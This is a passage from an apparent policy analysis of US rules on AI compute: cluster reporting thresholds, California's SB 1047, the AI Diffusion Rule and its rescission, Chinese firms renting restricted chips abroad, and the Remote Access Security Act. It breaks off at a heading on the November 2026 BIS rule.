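In September 2024 xAI announced that it had switched on a cluster of 100,000 H100s in Memphis. The cluster's speed was 1 per cent below the threshold if measured in 16-bit operations, and almost twice the threshold if measured in 8-bit operations. Nvidia also advertises "sparse" speeds, which assume that the chip can skip half the multiplications because the weights involved are zero. At the sparse 8-bit speed, about 25,000 H100s would have reached the threshold.

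BIS proposed permanent reporting rules in September 2024. These excluded sparse speeds and raised the minimum network speed to 300 gigabits a second, but still didn't specify the number format. TPP, which BIS already used for chip exports, would have solved the problem, because it gives an H100 the same score in either format.

A cluster at the threshold could perform 10^26 operations in under 12 days at peak speed, or about 29 days at 40 per cent of peak. A smaller cluster could do the same work more slowly. For example, 20,000 H100s fall below half the threshold even at 8 bits, but could complete a 16-bit run of that size in about five months at 40 per cent of peak. The government would therefore have learned from the reports where the fastest training could happen, but not everyone who could train such a model. The reports depended on Biden's order, which Trump revoked before BIS had finished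 the permanent rule.

California's SB 1047, a bill on the safety of advanced AI models, used the same figures of 10^20 operations and 100 gigabits but dropped the requirement that the machines be in one data centre. It also asked more of the operators. When a customer used enough compute to train a model covered by the bill, the operator had to:

- identify the customer and its business purpose, and assess whether it intended to train such a model;
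- keep records for seven years and show them to the state's attorney general on request; and
- be able to shut down promptly any of its machines that the customer was using to train or run models.

The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, and some modified versions of them. It treated American and foreign customers alike, so in this respect it was closer to Egan and Heim's scheme than to the Commerce proposal.

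But an operator had these duties only if its own cluster reached 10^20 operations a second. A company with 40,000 H100s would have been exempt whether its speed was measured at 16-bit or 8-bit precision, although a customer could have completed a 10^26-operation training run there in about ten weeks. The bill gave customers that disliked the checks a reason to choose a medium-sized provider, and SemiAnalysis's tests suggest that such providers often have weaker security than the largest clouds.

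Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected mainly that the bill singled out models by size and cost, which could give the public false confidence about smaller ones. SB 53, which California adopted a year later, regulates developers of frontier models but places no comparable duties on cluster operators.

### Splitting a run among providers

Splitting a training run among several providers also weakens any rule that relies on what one provider can see. If the reporting threshold is 10^26 operations and a developer divides a run of that size equally among four providers, each sees only 2.5 × 10^25, too little to trigger even a warning at half the threshold. The developer's own legal duties don't change, since it knows the total. Splitting still matters because providers' reports are supposed to reveal developers that don't report themselves.

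Pooling the providers' records would solve part of the problem, but only if each provider reported customers well below the main threshold, because a pool of customers above 10^26 would contain none of the four pieces. A reporting floor of 10^25 would expose an equal split among as many as ten providers. This wouldn't burden many small businesses, because even a quarter of a 10^26 run costs about $35 million at $2 per H100-hour.

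The providers would also need to count operations in the same way and over the same period, and to recognise a customer that used different company names. Recognising such a customer requires verified information about owners, so pooling depends on the identity checks. A government agency could add up the operations, or the providers could compare lists themselves, but competitors that exchange customer information may break antitrust law. Egan and Heim note that American regulators have accepted the sharing of information about cyber threats, and they recommend similar guidance for compute. They also mention private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest of their lists.

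Even a correct pooled total, like a single provider's billing records, wouldn't prove that a developer had trained one large model. Egan and Heim point out that developing a model can take two to four times as much compute as the final training run. Many totals above the threshold would therefore have innocent explanations. A pooled total is poor evidence of a violation, though it is a good reason to ask the developer what it did.

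How much this matters depends on what a developer loses by training in several places. Slow connections between sites normally leave the chips waiting for each other's results. Researchers have reduced these delays by letting each site train alone for a while before combining results. In *Streaming DiLoCo* (2025), a team at Google DeepMind reported cutting the necessary bandwidth about a hundredfold with similar model quality. Another Google study that year, *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, found that the method continued to work well as models grew, in tests on models of up to 10 billion parameters.

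These models are far smaller than those the thresholds were meant to cover. Prime Intellect, a chip marketplace, trained a 10-billion-parameter model across three continents in 2024, using roughly 6 × 10^22 operations. A run of 10^26 operations is more than 1,600 times larger. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that a company could spread a far larger run over about two dozen sites without much extra time or money, but it assumed dedicated high-capacity links between them. A company that owns all its sites can build such links more easily than a customer renting from four competing providers.

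The single-data-centre test in Biden's order was already a poor fit for large companies. Google had reported in 2023 that it trained its Gemini Ultra model across several data centres, which the order would have counted separately. Splitting a frontier-scale run on rented compute is probably still difficult, but it is becoming easier. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), Egan, Jakub Kryś and Yashvardhan Sharma warned that new training methods make splitting more likely and large runs harder to detect, though they thought export controls would remain useful.

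Pooling also works only among providers that take part. If one of the four is in a country with no such rule, the pool contains 7.5 × 10^25 operations and the run still appears below the threshold.

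## The AI Diffusion Rule: worldwide licences and country quotas

Customer checks and cluster reports would have given the government little information about data centres that foreign companies built abroad. In January 2025, a week before Joe Biden left office, BIS issued a much broader rule to influence where companies built large clusters. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), or AI Diffusion Rule, required a licence to send advanced AI chips to any country and set quotas for most countries. It took effect on 13 January, but exporters didn't have to comply until 15 May. Two days before that deadline, the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule.

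### Three groups of countries

Before the Diffusion Rule, exporters needed a licence to send advanced chips to about 40 countries, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). They also needed one to supply a company based in China or another D:5 country, wherever it operated. The rule extended the licence requirement worldwide for chips above the main 2023 thresholds. The narrower controls on less powerful chips stayed in place.

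BIS's treatment of an application depended on the country:

- *Allies.* BIS (2025) named 18: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. A company with its headquarters and its data centre in this group could usually buy chips without a licence, once it had certified that it would follow certain conditions.
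- *Macau and the D:5 countries.* BIS would refuse applications by default, including those for their companies' sites elsewhere.
- *Everyone else.* This middle group had about 120 countries, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*. BIS would approve applications by default until the country reached its quota, and then refuse them.

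Each middle country's quota for 2025 to 2027 was 790 million TPP, as set out in BIS's *§ 742.6 Regional stability*. In H100s, that is:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 49,900

This was about half the size of the cluster that xAI had switched on in Memphis four months earlier. A government could double its country's quota by giving the United States security assurances. The quota limited the running total of chips BIS had licensed since the start of 2025, so older chips and those that needed no licence didn't count towards it.

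### The exemption for small orders

A buyer outside Macau and the D:5 countries could import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. Under BIS's *§ 740.29 License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)*, the limit applied to the buyer's ultimate parent company and to combined purchases from all sellers, so a company couldn't raise its limit by ordering through several subsidiaries or suppliers. The buyer had to certify that it was under the limit, and the seller had to notify BIS before a shipment of 3.2 million TPP, or about 200 H100s.

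The limit restarted every January, so a company could have bought 1,700 chips in December and another 1,700 a few weeks later. The exemption also depended on companies being honest about who their owners were. Someone who set up ten companies with no visible connection could have imported 17,000 chips a year.

### Approved data-centre operators

A company that wanted more could apply to become a "validated end user", an operator that BIS had approved in advance. Companies from the United States and the 18 allies were eligible for universal status, a single authorisation that let them build data centres anywhere outside Macau and the D:5 countries after giving BIS 180 days' notice of each new location.

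Universal operators had to keep at least 75 per cent of their AI computing power in the United States and the allied countries, and could put no more than 7 per cent in any one country outside that group. American operators also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States.

National status covered one country at a time and was open to companies from anywhere except Macau and the D:5 countries, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. A company from a middle country also needed its government to have an arrangement with the United States. The White House's summary of the rule put the limit for each national operator at about 320,000 advanced chips over two years, far above the ordinary quota for a whole country.

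Both kinds of operator had to meet the security level that the US government requires of cloud services that handle its most sensitive unclassified data, and an outside assessor had to confirm this every year. BIS also required windowless server rooms, vetted staff, and either round-the-clock patrols or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response. Operators had to account for their chips twice a year and end any dependence on advanced Chinese AI chips.

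Some conditions were meant to prevent the theft of model weights. An operator had to limit how fast data could leave through any connection that gave access to the weights. If a thief could extract the whole model within six months at that speed, the connection could offer only a narrow, reviewed set of functions. For a model with a terabyte of weights, this restriction would apply at speeds of about 63 kilobytes a second or more, which is slower than an ordinary home internet connection.

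### Model weights and cloud training

The rule also created the first US export control on model weights. It covered the unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10^26 operations. Sending them abroad would require a licence, which BIS would refuse by default if the recipient's headquarters were outside the allied group. The control extended to models trained abroad on chips subject to US export law.

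The threshold could rise as published models improved. BIS would not control a closed model trained with less computation than a developer would need to match the best published model. Controlling a model's weights achieves little when anyone can download an equally good model. The text didn't limit this comparison to American models, so a Chinese company could have loosened the American control by publishing a model better than any already available.

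BIS extended the rule to cloud providers by adding a warning sign to its guidance for exporters. If a provider rented out machines to train a controlled model for a customer from outside the allied group, BIS would presume a "substantial risk" that the weights would go abroad illegally. The provider could then be guilty of aiding the violation. To protect itself, it was supposed to ask whether the customer planned to export the model, and then either apply for a licence or tell the customer to do so.

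Approved operators faced a stricter limit. Without permission from BIS, they couldn't train a controlled model for such a customer, even in a data centre in Virginia. So an Indian or Swiss company would have needed American permission to train a frontier model on an approved operator's cloud. BIS did let these operators rent out chips for inference.

### A 10,000-chip project in Poland

Poland belongs to the European Union and NATO, but BIS put it in the middle group. A data centre there with 10,000 H100s would have drawn about 14 megawatts and had an aggregate TPP of 158 million, a fifth of Poland's quota. The table shows how different buyers could have obtained the chips for it.

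| Buyer | Route | Main constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Polish university that needs only 1,000 of the chips | Small-order exemption | A certificate that it is under the annual limit |
| Polish cloud company | Ordinary licence | Approval by default, until Poland reaches its quota |
| Polish cloud company willing to meet the security standards | National status | Cost of the standards, and an arrangement between the two governments |
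| Large American cloud company | Universal status | At least 143,000 H100s in total, so that 10,000 are no more than 7 per cent |
| German cloud company with 50,000 H100s elsewhere | Ordinary licence | Universal status would limit it to fewer than 4,000 chips in Poland |
| Polish subsidiary of a Chinese company | Ordinary licence | Refusal by default, for any quantity |

The small-order exemption alone would have been too small for the full project, since a company would have needed six years' allowances to collect 10,000 chips. Five projects of this size under ordinary licences would have slightly exceeded Poland's three-year quota.

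The German company's position is less clear than it appears in the table. BIS promised to approve applications from allied countries' companies by default, but it also promised to refuse applications for any middle country that had used up its quota. It is unclear from the rule's text which policy would have applied to a German company in Poland once Poland's quota had run out.

### The case for the rule

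Displacement was partly the aim. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* describes keeping most AI data centres in the United States and allied countries as one of the rule's purposes. A company that couldn't get 100,000 chips for a middle country might build in France or Texas instead, and the United States would gain if those sites were more secure. In that case, the risk ratio *r* in the earlier displacement formula would be below one.

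BIS justified the rule mainly with 2024 US intelligence and homeland security assessments that advanced models could support cyberattacks and help people without expert training make chemical or biological weapons. This evidence about what models might do doesn't show that a data centre in Warsaw is less secure than one in Paris, and national borders are a crude guide to data-centre security. The security standards for approved operators were better targeted, because they addressed the kind of weaknesses that SemiAnalysis later found at small cloud providers. But the rule set no comparable standards for buyers that used the small-order exemption.

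Supporters could also point to indirect routes into China. Before the rule, a seller could ship chips to Malaysia or Singapore without a licence if it had no reason to think the buyer was Chinese-owned. A worldwide licence requirement would let BIS examine large buyers before the chips left, and the quota would limit how many chips a front company could get if it deceived BIS.

Chinese companies were already renting restricted chips in South-East Asia by then, so the concern had some basis. BIS raised it again in November 2026, when it described Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil as having "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Because BIS singled out only five countries, its assessment supports closer scrutiny of some countries but is weak support for quotas on 120.

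The Diffusion Rule would also have left out much AI training on rented chips, because its cloud provisions applied only to training runs of at least 10^26 operations. Even if DeepSeek's chips had run at peak 8-bit speed, the chip-hours it reported for its V3 model would amount to about 2 × 10^25 operations. A Chinese company could have trained a model of that size on rented chips without triggering the rule's new warning sign.

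### The case against it

Poland was one of 17 European Union members in the middle group, while the other ten were classed as allies. ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets* quotes Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesperson, as saying that EU countries were an economic opportunity for the United States and "not a security risk". The division was especially awkward for a single market, because a company could have opened a data centre in Germany with few formalities but would have needed an American licence to move the same servers across the Polish border. This problem was clear from the published list of countries, without any forecast of the rule's effects.

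The diplomatic harm was harder to judge. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told the Senate in May 2025 that the rule had signalled to 120 countries that they might not be able to rely on American AI. ABC News also reports strong opposition from those countries, which gives his claim some support, though Microsoft had a commercial interest in selling to them.

Critics also expected a heavy administrative burden. The exemption would have spared most universities and small firms, but a Portuguese company that wanted 2,000 chips would have needed a licence or approved status for what had been an ordinary purchase. Approved status required continuous reporting and annual assessments, which smaller providers would have found harder to afford.

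The location limits made this worse because they were percentages. If all of Google's roughly 5 million H100-equivalents counted, the 7 per cent limit would have let it put 350,000 in Poland, seven times the country's ordinary quota. A company with 50,000 chips and the same status could have put at most 3,500 there. The rule would thus have given the largest American clouds the easiest access to foreign markets. Smith's testimony shows that they still disliked the rule, which could reduce their sales by shrinking the whole market even as it gave them an advantage over competitors.

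Nvidia and AMD argued that the limits would push some countries towards Chinese suppliers. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* reports a longer-term version, in which competitors fill the gap and eventually match American technology. Competitors could have filled little of that gap in the short term. By BIS's estimate, Huawei's entire 2025 output would have filled the quotas of at most about four middle-tier countries, and Chinese customers wanted those chips too. The argument is more convincing for the 2030s, or for a government that wanted only a few thousand chips and resented having to ask Washington.

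### What could have been tested

These effects would have pulled in opposite directions. Suppose the quotas had blocked 100 units of activity, each carrying one unit of risk. If 80 moved to secured allied sites with half the risk per unit, and 20 moved to data centres with Chinese chips and three times the risk, the total would be:

80 × 0.5 + 20 × 3 = 100

Risk would be unchanged. If 10 units instead of 20 went to the riskier sites, it would fall to 75. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the two sides could agree about the mechanism and still disagree about the rule. The rule's effect on risk depends on where blocked projects would have gone, which was never observed because the rule never blocked any.

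Researchers can test some of the assumptions. They could count the chips each middle country adds between 2025 and 2027 to see which would have exceeded their quotas. If only five countries would have reached the quota, it would have done less harm, and changed behaviour less, than either side claimed. Researchers could also look for projects that companies cancelled, moved or sped up between January and May 2025, when they still expected to have to comply. Sales of Chinese chips in the middle group since then would show how attractive those chips are without quotas. None of this would show what refused buyers would have done, and the argument about Chinese suppliers depends mainly on that.

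### From non-enforcement to rescission

The Commerce Department announced on 13 May 2025 that it had told its staff not to enforce the rule. It called the policy "ill-conceived and counterproductive", according to *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. Commerce also said the requirements would have stifled American innovation and burdened companies. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a simpler one, the law firm Jenner & Block reports.

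But the announcement did not remove the rule, which stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations for another 18 months. The announcement also came in two versions. In one, Commerce said it had "announced" the rescission, and in the other that it had "initiated" it. GAO decided in May 2026 that Commerce had not rescinded the Diffusion Rule, but that Commerce's policy of not enforcing it was itself a rule, which Commerce had to submit to Congress.

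Exporters also had to work out which parts of the text still applied. The Diffusion Rule had rewritten the paragraph that required licences for Chinese-owned companies outside China, and some exporters wondered whether BIS had suspended that requirement too. According to Crowell & Moring (2026), BIS later confirmed that it hadn't, because the requirement predated the Diffusion Rule. The paragraph therefore still applied to a Chinese company's data centre in Poland, but not to a Polish company's.

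Finding a replacement took longer than expected. In its spring 2025 regulatory agenda, BIS planned to rescind only "portions" of the rule and issue a more streamlined framework, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). BIS sent a draft to the White House for review in February 2026 and withdrew it about two weeks later.

*US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule* (Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters) describes a draft that replaced country quotas with tiers for projects. Orders of up to 1,000 Nvidia GB300 chips would have gone through a quick procedure. Larger buyers would have had to accept American inspections, and those with 200,000 or more chips in one country would also have had to invest in AI infrastructure in the United States. An official told Reuters that this was only an early draft. The draft still suggests that the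 administration objected more to the rule's country groups than to its idea of tighter conditions for larger clusters.

BIS formally ended the Diffusion Rule with a rule released on 16 November 2026, which made licences depend on whether a data centre serves Chinese and other D:5 companies. The new rule removed the country groups and the approved-operator programme, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The reason BIS gave, as quoted by The Vanguard USA, was that the Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced".

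## Renting restricted chips abroad and the Remote Access Security Act

While the Diffusion Rule went unenforced, Chinese companies kept renting chips in Malaysia, Indonesia and Japan that American sellers could not have shipped to them in China. US export law controlled who could buy an advanced chip and where it could be shipped, but mostly did not control who used it over a network. A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would let BIS require a licence for such remote use.

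### Why renting a chip was not an export

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives BIS its power over chips, covers exports, re-exports and in-country transfers. When a company in Shanghai rents a server in Johor, the server makes none of these movements. BIS had already taken a narrow view of cloud computing in three advisory opinions, which are its replies to companies that ask how the rules apply to them. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) summarises them:

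- In 2009 BIS said that when a customer produces controlled data on rented machines and sends it abroad, the customer is the exporter and the provider is not.
- In 2011 it concluded that the provider therefore needs no export licence for foreign IT staff who can see such data.
- In 2014 it said that letting people use software in the cloud is not an export of the software, as long as they don't download it.

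BIS wrote these opinions about particular services, years before it restricted AI chips, but cloud providers based their compliance work on them. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) warns that the bill would disrupt a nearly twenty-year-old understanding.

BIS treats remote access to technology differently from remote access to hardware. Under a 2016 rule, a company can store an encrypted chip design on a German server without exporting it, but it exports the design once it gives an engineer in Shanghai the password. The company can give the same engineer the password to eight H100s in the same building without exporting anything.

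BIS acknowledged the problem in October 2023, when it revised the chip rules and asked the public how it should deal with customers who develop AI models on rented machines. On 13 May 2025, the day it stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule, it warned that a supplier might need a licence to send chips to a foreign cloud provider if the supplier knew that the provider would use them to train a model for a Chinese company, and that the model would serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The warning did not cover renting chips to train an ordinary chatbot, and a supplier would rarely know a model's purpose before it was trained.

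The May 2026 guidance upheld the licence requirement for Chinese-owned buyers abroad but didn't settle what a data centre's customers could do. According to Crowell & Moring, BIS also said that genuine data-centre operators didn't have to stop using or servicing chips they already had.

### Why the chips went to South-East Asia

A Chinese company would therefore need a licence to fill a data centre in Johor with these chips, while a Malaysian company could install the same chips for the same Chinese users without one. ByteDance and Alibaba applied to buy 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, and BIS returned the applications without acting on them. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies were already renting about as much computing power abroad as those chips would have provided.

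Renters could also get better chips than licensed buyers could. The January 2026 rule let approved companies in China buy H200s, reportedly up to 75,000 each, but not Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, points out that renters faced neither limit.

The press has reported several such deals. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) describes how INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, and how a $1.2 billion deal gave Tencent access to 15,000 B200s from a Japanese provider. Tan called these arrangements "perfectly legal" in May 2026, but BIS claimed in November 2026 that supplying chips for such a purpose had been illegal since 2023.

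Tighter limits on sales seem to have increased demand for rentals. Sources cited by TechSpot described a steady move to offshore clusters after April 2025, when Washington restricted the H20. A data-centre executive in Singapore called leasing "an obvious choice" for Chinese customers who wanted the best hardware without breaking the rules.

Osawa and Holmes reported in *Google, Microsoft Help Chinese Firms Skirt Ban on Nvidia Chips* that both American companies offered Chinese customers Nvidia chips in data centres outside China. But other operators own most of the large sites that researchers have linked to Chinese tenants. ChinaTalk found that three sites in Johor hold roughly 94 per cent of the compute that Epoch AI tracks at such overseas sites. DayOne runs two of the three and earns 69 per cent of its revenue from one customer, probably ByteDance. Garcia Herrero (2026) writes in *ASEAN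 data center boom hit by US chip controls* that Chinese firms dominate the region's market for renting American chips.

Some of Malaysia's data centre boom would have happened even if export controls didn't limit which chips Chinese companies could buy. UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips* also mentions the country's fairly cheap electricity and its links to submarine cables. Singapore's limits on new data centres sent investment across the border too.

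### How much Chinese companies rent

Cloud providers don't publish how much computing power they rent to Chinese companies, and the four largest American providers gave ChinaTalk no figure when it asked. Researchers therefore start from reported deals. King's total for these deals is 670,000 H100-equivalents. She treats this as a lower bound but thinks the true number is probably close to it if the reports are accurate.

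Her upper bound is about 9 million H100-equivalents. She starts with the 20 million sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025 and subtracts those sold to China, those owned by companies that don't rent them out, and those used by leading American developers. The result is an upper limit on how much was available to rent, and Chinese companies may have rented far less.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in April 2026, estimated rented compute with a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws many random combinations of uncertain inputs. It used a range of possible sizes for each known project and a multiplier, necessarily a guess, for undiscovered deals. The median was 1.03 million H100-equivalents, with a range from 600,000 to 1.8 million. Another ChinaTalk writer worked from the needs of China's AI models and reached the same figure for the country's total compute, 2.8 million.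 The match can't confirm the rented part, and the writer conceded that both totals might be wrong in ways that cancel out.

In October 2026 the Institute for Progress estimated that remote access would supply about 24 per cent of China's compute by the end of 2026 and 31 per cent by the end of 2027. It estimated that about three-quarters of this remote capacity was in South-East Asia. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* gives the quantities behind these percentages, and the table compares those quantities with the other estimates. The two totals marked "implied" come from dividing by the percentages that King and ChinaTalk published.

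| Estimate | Rented compute (H100-equivalents) | China's total, including rentals | Share rented |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk, April 2026 | 1.03 million | 2.8 million | Over a third |
| King, May 2026 | 670,000 | 1.8 million (implied) | Over a third |
| Institute for Progress, end of 2026 | About 1 million | 4.6 million | 24% |
| ChinaTalk, November 2026 | 1.2 million | About 6 million (implied) | About a fifth |
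| Institute for Progress, end of 2027 | 2.8 million | 8.8 million | 31% |

King's 670,000 and the Institute for Progress's 24 per cent are closer than they look. King counted chips in deals that the press had reported by May, while the Institute forecast a share of all the chips China would have by the end of the year. King's figure would be about 15 per cent of the Institute's total. Unreported deals or new data-centre buildings could explain the remaining difference, since ChinaTalk counts about 700,000 H100-equivalents added at sites in Johor and nearby Batam between January and October.

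The estimates disagree much more about China's total than about its rentals. The rented share in the table falls from over a third to a fifth because the later totals are larger, not because rented compute fell. The agreement on roughly a million is only moderately reassuring, because King and ChinaTalk both rely heavily on press reports of the same few projects.

Rented chips may also matter more for training than their share suggests. ChinaTalk's November article estimates that they provide a third of the compute China can use for its most advanced models, because they sit in larger clusters than Chinese-made chips do. Their distance from China is probably not a serious obstacle to large training runs, since the chips in a run mostly exchange data with one another inside the data centre. ChinaTalk's April article had questioned whether they would suit such runs because of the delay in sending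 data. ChinaTalk also cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, that found signs of Blackwell chips in six leading models from four Chinese developers, who could only have obtained the chips by renting or smuggling them.

### The House and Senate texts

The House first passed a version of the Remote Access Security Act in September 2024, but the Senate didn't act on it. Representative Mike Lawler reintroduced the bill in April 2025, and the House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. The bill would add remote access to the activities that BIS may license and punish. It would not ban any rental by itself, and BIS would then have to write the regulations.

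The House text of the *Remote Access Security Act* (Congressional Record, 2026) defines remote access as a foreign person's use, through a network, of an item under US jurisdiction that is located elsewhere. The definition would cover any foreign person and any such item, including ordinary goods that rarely need an export licence. The main limit is that the Secretary of Commerce must determine that the use "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy. BIS would also have to tell two congressional committees what risk a planned regulation addressed and how it might affect the economy, but it wouldn't need their approval.

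At least one supporter, the cosponsor Michael Baumgartner, described the bill as narrower than it was. He told the House that remote access meant access by people from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China. The text before the House had no such limit, though the Senate's version does.

Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden introduced that version in December 2025. It applies to the governments, companies and residents of those four countries, with Hong Kong and Macau included. It covers only items on the Commerce Control List (BIS's catalogue of sensitive goods, software and technology), and only when the customer reaches them through a "cloud infrastructure service". The bill's examples of high-risk uses include abusive surveillance and training models for automated cyberattacks (Office of Senator Dave McCormick, *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act*, 2025).

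McCormick said that BIS had "no authority to require a license" for remote access, while Tan writes that BIS could already restrict foreign data centres by attaching conditions to the chips it lets them buy. Both can be right, because BIS controlled the sale of the chip and could use that control to influence what the buyer did with it. It had no similar control over data centres inside the United States, because a domestic sale isn't an export even when the buyer has a foreign parent. Tan thinks it makes sense to cover both foreign and American data centres, since a rule on foreign ones alone would encourage Chinese companies to rent in America.

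### Testing the service definitions

The Senate text covers only infrastructure as a service (IaaS), as defined by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), recommends adding platform as a service (PaaS). The House text does not limit the type of service and appears to include software as a service (SaaS). The table shows whether BIS could require a licence for three Chinese customers under each definition.

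| Customer | IaaS only (Senate text) | IaaS and PaaS (IAPS proposal) | IaaS, PaaS and SaaS (House text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rents bare machines with B200 chips to train a model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Trains the same model on a managed platform that uses B200s | No | Yes | Yes |
| Uses online accounting software | No | No | Yes, if the Secretary finds a serious risk |

A customer on a managed platform (PaaS) gets the same model from the same chips as one that rents bare machines, so the Senate text would give providers a reason to repackage rentals as platforms. This is a strong argument for including PaaS.

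IAPS's proposed wording would cover managed services that let a customer "develop, train, fine-tune, or operate" an AI model. "Operate" could cover more than the other verbs, because many cloud platforms let customers run models built by other companies, which for the customer differs little from using finished software. Congress could draw a clearer line by covering only models that the customer supplies or modifies.

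BIS would probably not regulate accounting software. But the House text would give foreign users of ordinary American software little legal protection, so they would have to rely on the Secretary's judgement. IAPS would reduce this risk by limiting the law to items on the Commerce Control List, as the Senate's version does.

### Access to AI models

ChatGPT is software as a service too, and someone in Paris can use it without downloading the model. BIS's 2014 opinion suggests that such use isn't an export of the software. Under the House text, BIS could require a licence for that use, whether the user is in France or China.

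The government has already tried to restrict access to models without such a clear power. According to IAPS, the Commerce Secretary told Anthropic in a 2026 letter that it needed a licence to export or transfer its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to foreign nationals anywhere. The letter relied on controls meant for military intelligence, and applied to sending or taking a model out of the United States "in any manner". It is unclear whether this includes answering a foreign user's question, because the model's weights never leave the server. Anthropic shut off access through its own service, so IAPS infers that the company thought remote use was covered.

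According to IAPS, including SaaS would give Congress an opportunity to spell out what BIS may and may not do, so that officials rely less on powers designed for something else. The House text contains few such limits. Its supporters presented it on the floor mainly as a way to stop China from using American chips, but control over who abroad may use American AI models is a much larger power. A separate provision on models, with its own threshold, would give Congress a better chance to decide whether it wants BIS to have that power.

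### Whether rental is safer than sale

Heim and Egan compared rented chips with sold ones and concluded that there should not be a general ban on rentals. A provider can measure a customer's use and cut it off, so they proposed denying large amounts of compute to companies on the Entity List while letting other Chinese customers rent. They expected American developers to reach each new generation of models first, which would let the government learn of a serious danger in time to tighten the rules. They warned that a blanket ban would push customers towards countries with less regulation and give China another reason to build its own industry.

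Tan describes two further advantages of rental. US intelligence agencies can legally collect information about foreigners from American cloud providers, which might show them what Chinese developers are doing. Washington could also threaten to cut off access in a crisis, though probably only once, because Beijing would then depend less on American chips.

This argument is weak because few of these safeguards were operating. Providers generally say they don't monitor what customers run. Before November 2026, no general rule required Malaysian operators to tell the US government which Chinese companies they served. The intelligence powers apply to American providers, and Tan thinks Chinese companies probably prefer data centres in other countries for that reason.

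Cutting off access also comes too late for any model the customer has already trained, because the customer can copy the weights home. Tencent's 15,000 B200s could perform 10^25 operations in about nine days if they ran at 40 per cent of their peak 16-bit speed. Many rental contracts in South-East Asia last five to seven years, roughly the working life of an AI chip, so unless somebody intervenes, they give the customer nearly everything a sale would.

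However, the US government can intervene when chips are rented. In early November 2026 Oracle cancelled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent after US officials raised concerns. Washington could hardly have recovered the chips if they had been sold and shipped to China. But Oracle is an American company with much to lose from a dispute with its own government, so the case is weaker evidence of how operators elsewhere would respond. They might still comply if they feared losing access to new chips. Renting chips is safer than selling them when someone checks the customers and the provider has a reason to comply.

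Some opponents of controls doubt that individual rentals are large enough to be worth restricting. Tan notes that INF Tech's 2,300 chips were far too few to train a new frontier model. But they could still train a capable one. If 2,300 B200s ran as efficiently as the H800s DeepSeek used to train V3, they could repeat that training run in roughly three weeks.

A more serious objection is that foreign data centres would have to investigate their customers, and some might switch to Chinese chips to avoid the work, although China has few to export at present. Beijing could also retaliate. In 2025, after the United States extended its export controls to majority-owned subsidiaries of restricted Chinese companies, China imposed sweeping limits on exports of rare earths, which American weapons makers need for magnets.

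### The bill in December 2026

The Act still appears to be pending in the Senate, with no sign of a vote. In July, Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) gave it a "meaningful chance" of passing, either alone or as part of the annual defence bill. But a motion to begin Senate debate on the defence bill had already failed on 14 July, with 50 votes in favour and 46 against, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. It needed 60 votes to pass.

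Congress was still working on defence legislation in early December, so the Act could still pass as part of it. If the Act doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. BIS has used its existing power over chip supplies to restrict foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies, but a Chinese company can still rent the same chips in Virginia.

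## The November 2026 rule on overseas data centres

The Trump administration restricted remote access to advanced chips while the Remote Access Security Act was still before the Senate. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. The rule still works through licences for supplying chips, but whether a supplier needs one now depends partly on who will use the chips remotely. BIS wants to stop companies from China and the other D:5 countries from using American chips abroad to train and run advanced models, which it says could support weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation.

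The rule added section 744.24 to the export regulations for data centres that serve these companies. BIS also announced a broad reading of an older section, 744.23, and began requiring licences for shipments to five countries.

### Which data centres need a licence

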